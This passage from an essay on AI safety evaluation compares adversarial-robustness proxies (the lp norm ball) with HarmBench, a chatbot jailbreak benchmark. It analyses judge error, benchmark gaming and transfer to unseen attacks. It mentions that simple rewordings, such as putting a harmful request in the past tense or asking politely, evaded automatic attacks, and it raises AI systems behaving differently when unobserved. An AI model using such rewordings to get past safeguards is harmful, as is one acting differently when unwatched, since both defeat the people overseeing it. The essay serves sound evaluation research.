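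When researchers optimise the score without improving the property it is meant to measure, the gap between the two is large. The defence in Carlini's recording scored 100%, but its true robust accuracy was at most about 5%.

A model can have the property researchers aimed for and still be far from safe if they chose the wrong property. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted attacks within the lp ball well, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background.

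On CIFAR-10, the first failure, a gap between the score and the property it was meant to measure, was by far the more visible until 2020. Such a gap can arise without dishonesty. Suppose 100 laboratories each invent a useless defence, and a faulty test makes five of them look good. Those five are published, while the other 95 laboratories see that their idea has failed and publish nothing. Every published defence is then useless, although everyone reported their results honestly. Adaptive attacks and the leaderboard later exposed much of this gap.

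MNIST gives the clearest example of a network meeting the lp standard without classifying images as people do. A certificate proves that a network is robust by the lp definition, yet a certified network mostly disagreed with people about digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

The evidence on photographs is mixed. FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that the best defences could largely prevent imperceptible attacks but still failed against visible ones. The first claim is too generous for CIFAR-10, where even the 2024 record holder fails on about a quarter of images under attacks inside the ball. Because no model has fully achieved robustness inside the ball on CIFAR-10, nobody knows how useful it would be. Training against attacks inside the ball also gave partial protection against several other attacks.

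Simpler tasks and stronger attacks reduce the error in measuring robustness inside the lp ball, which is the problem Schwinn and colleagues mostly have in mind. Only tests outside the ball, which Hendrycks and colleagues asked for, can reveal the gap between that robustness and safety. A field that fixes only the measurement error may widen this gap, because a reliable score makes it easier to optimize for the wrong property.

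### Questions for a proxy, tried on HarmBench

The history suggests questions to ask of any safety proxy. HarmBench, a 2024 chatbot benchmark, is a useful test case because it differs from the norm ball in almost every respect. Researchers attack a chatbot to make it carry out harmful requests, then use another language model to check whether each attack succeeded. The score is the share of attacks that work, so lower is better.

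Whether a good score on a proxy is necessary depends on the goal. *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022) listed three goals that researchers might have: general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks. Robustness within the norm ball was mostly necessary for withstanding the worst possible attack, since a harmless change should not alter the label. It was less clear whether it was necessary for withstanding practical attacks.

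A chatbot that gives working instructions for a bomb has clearly failed, so HarmBench also tests something necessary when it includes requests like this. But Schwinn and colleagues point out that it counts copyright violations too, and that some developers never trained their models to withhold copyrighted text. Suppose 100 of a test's 400 requests ask for such text. One chatbot recites all 100 texts and refuses everything else. Another recites nothing but gives dangerous help with 100 of the other requests. Both score 25%, though most people would consider the second much more dangerous. Separate scores for each kind of harm would solve this problem.

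A proxy should also let outsiders expose a false claim. This was the norm ball's greatest strength. With HarmBench, anyone can publish a request that gets a dangerous answer, but the overall score depends on the judge. Let s be the true share of successful attacks, a the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly calls harmful, and b the share of harmful answers that it misses. Then:

measured success = s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a

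If an automated judge mislabels 20% of successful attacks and 20% of failed ones, a true success rate of 10% gives a measured rate of 26%. A defence that cuts the true rate by four fifths, to 2%, lowers the measured rate by less than a fifth, to about 21%. In early 2025 Schwinn and colleagues cited studies in which judges were often only slightly better than random guessing, so an error rate of 20% may have been optimistic for some of them. People are not a perfect replacement, because non-experts find it hard to tell whether instructions for a bomb would really work, as Rando and colleagues note.

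Outsiders also need a fixed model and enough computing power to test a defence. Schwinn and colleagues expected fewer independent tests of language model defences than there had been of image defences, because testing language models takes much more computing power.

Gains on a proxy may not transfer to attacks that nobody used during development. The gains from norm-ball training transferred partly, and too much of this training sometimes did harm. Early signs for chatbots were poor, as automatic attacks had missed simple rewordings such as putting a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely. A developer could test transfer by setting aside whole families of attack, such as changes of tense, and using them only after training is over. Without such a test, a better HarmBench score may only mean that the chatbot has learned to recognise the benchmark's attacks.

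A perfect score should also mean that a system has done the task perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a perfect robust accuracy score would have required a classifier to keep labelling some pictures as horses after perturbations had made them look like something else. On HarmBench, a perfect score is too easy to get, because a useless chatbot that refuses every request gets one. The benchmark therefore needs to be paired with a measure of helpfulness, as robust accuracy needs to be paired with clean accuracy. Helpfulness is much harder to measure than clean accuracy because people use chatbots for so many different things.

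The other end of HarmBench's scale is unclear too, because automatic attacks often fail even on undefended models. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time on an undefended chatbot and 10% of the time on a defended one, the defence may have made the chatbot safer, or it may only have disrupted a weak attack. Norm-ball evaluations had a better reference point, because standard attacks could reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about 0%.

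Finally, researchers based the norm ball's limits on a rough idea of human perception and a wish to compare results, and nobody studied real attackers to set them. HarmBench doesn't restrict the attacker's text, but somebody still had to choose the list of requests, the attacks and the amount of computation. Those choices make comparison and automation easier, which are good reasons for them, but the resulting score doesn't measure what a determined person could do in a weekend. A developer who wants to know that should hire some such people and measure how long they take.

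By these tests, HarmBench measures something closer to a danger people care about than the norm ball does, but measures it less reliably. It can show that a chatbot is unsafe, but a low score is weak evidence that it is safe, especially if the developer trained against the same attacks or used a similar judge as a filter.

### How far the lesson reaches

The norm ball is only one case, and people discuss it partly because it went badly. A fair study of safety proxies would include some that worked. FAR.AI offers cryptography as a more hopeful precedent. Codebreakers broke one cipher after another for decades, including, in 1999, a standard introduced in 1975. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense scrutiny. Someone who saw only the early record might have concluded that secure ciphers were impossible.

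Nobody knows what would have happened without the norm ball. The same researchers might have spent ten years on realistic attackers and produced better filters for spam and malware. They might also have produced thousands of results that nobody could compare and never have developed adversarial training. Neither the bird-or-bicycle contest, which apparently never opened in full, nor the work on language models can settle the question.

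The norm ball also had much less influence on products than a safety benchmark might have. In *Making Adversarial ML Practical* (February 2024), Carlini observed that the largest models did not use adversarial training or randomized smoothing against adversarial examples, and that the field had "little practical impact". An inflated robustness score mostly wasted other researchers' time. If a company or a government used a benchmark to decide whether to release a powerful system, an inflated score could do far more damage, and the people being scored would have a much stronger motive to raise their scores by any means.

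Some safety problems may be easier than the norm ball in one respect, because they can tolerate small mistakes. FAR.AI imagines a self-driving car whose learned judge gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 points for circling the block when certain stickers are in view, and −10 for a crash. An attacker with the right stickers can make the car circle the block but can't make the judge score a crash highly. The judge has an adversarial example, but the worst outcome is a delay. Robust accuracy counts every wrong label equally, so it can't distinguish this system from one whose mistakes are deadly.

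The biggest difference between measuring image robustness and measuring safety is that image researchers knew what counted as success. Nearly every picture had a correct label, so anyone could see that a network had failed when it called a 3 an 8, and a computer could check whether a change was allowed. Even so, researchers took years to find out that many defences didn't work. Researchers who want to measure whether an AI system is honest, or whether it would behave the same way when nobody was watching, have no such labels. They could repeat both of the mistakes made with the norm ball and have much more trouble noticing.
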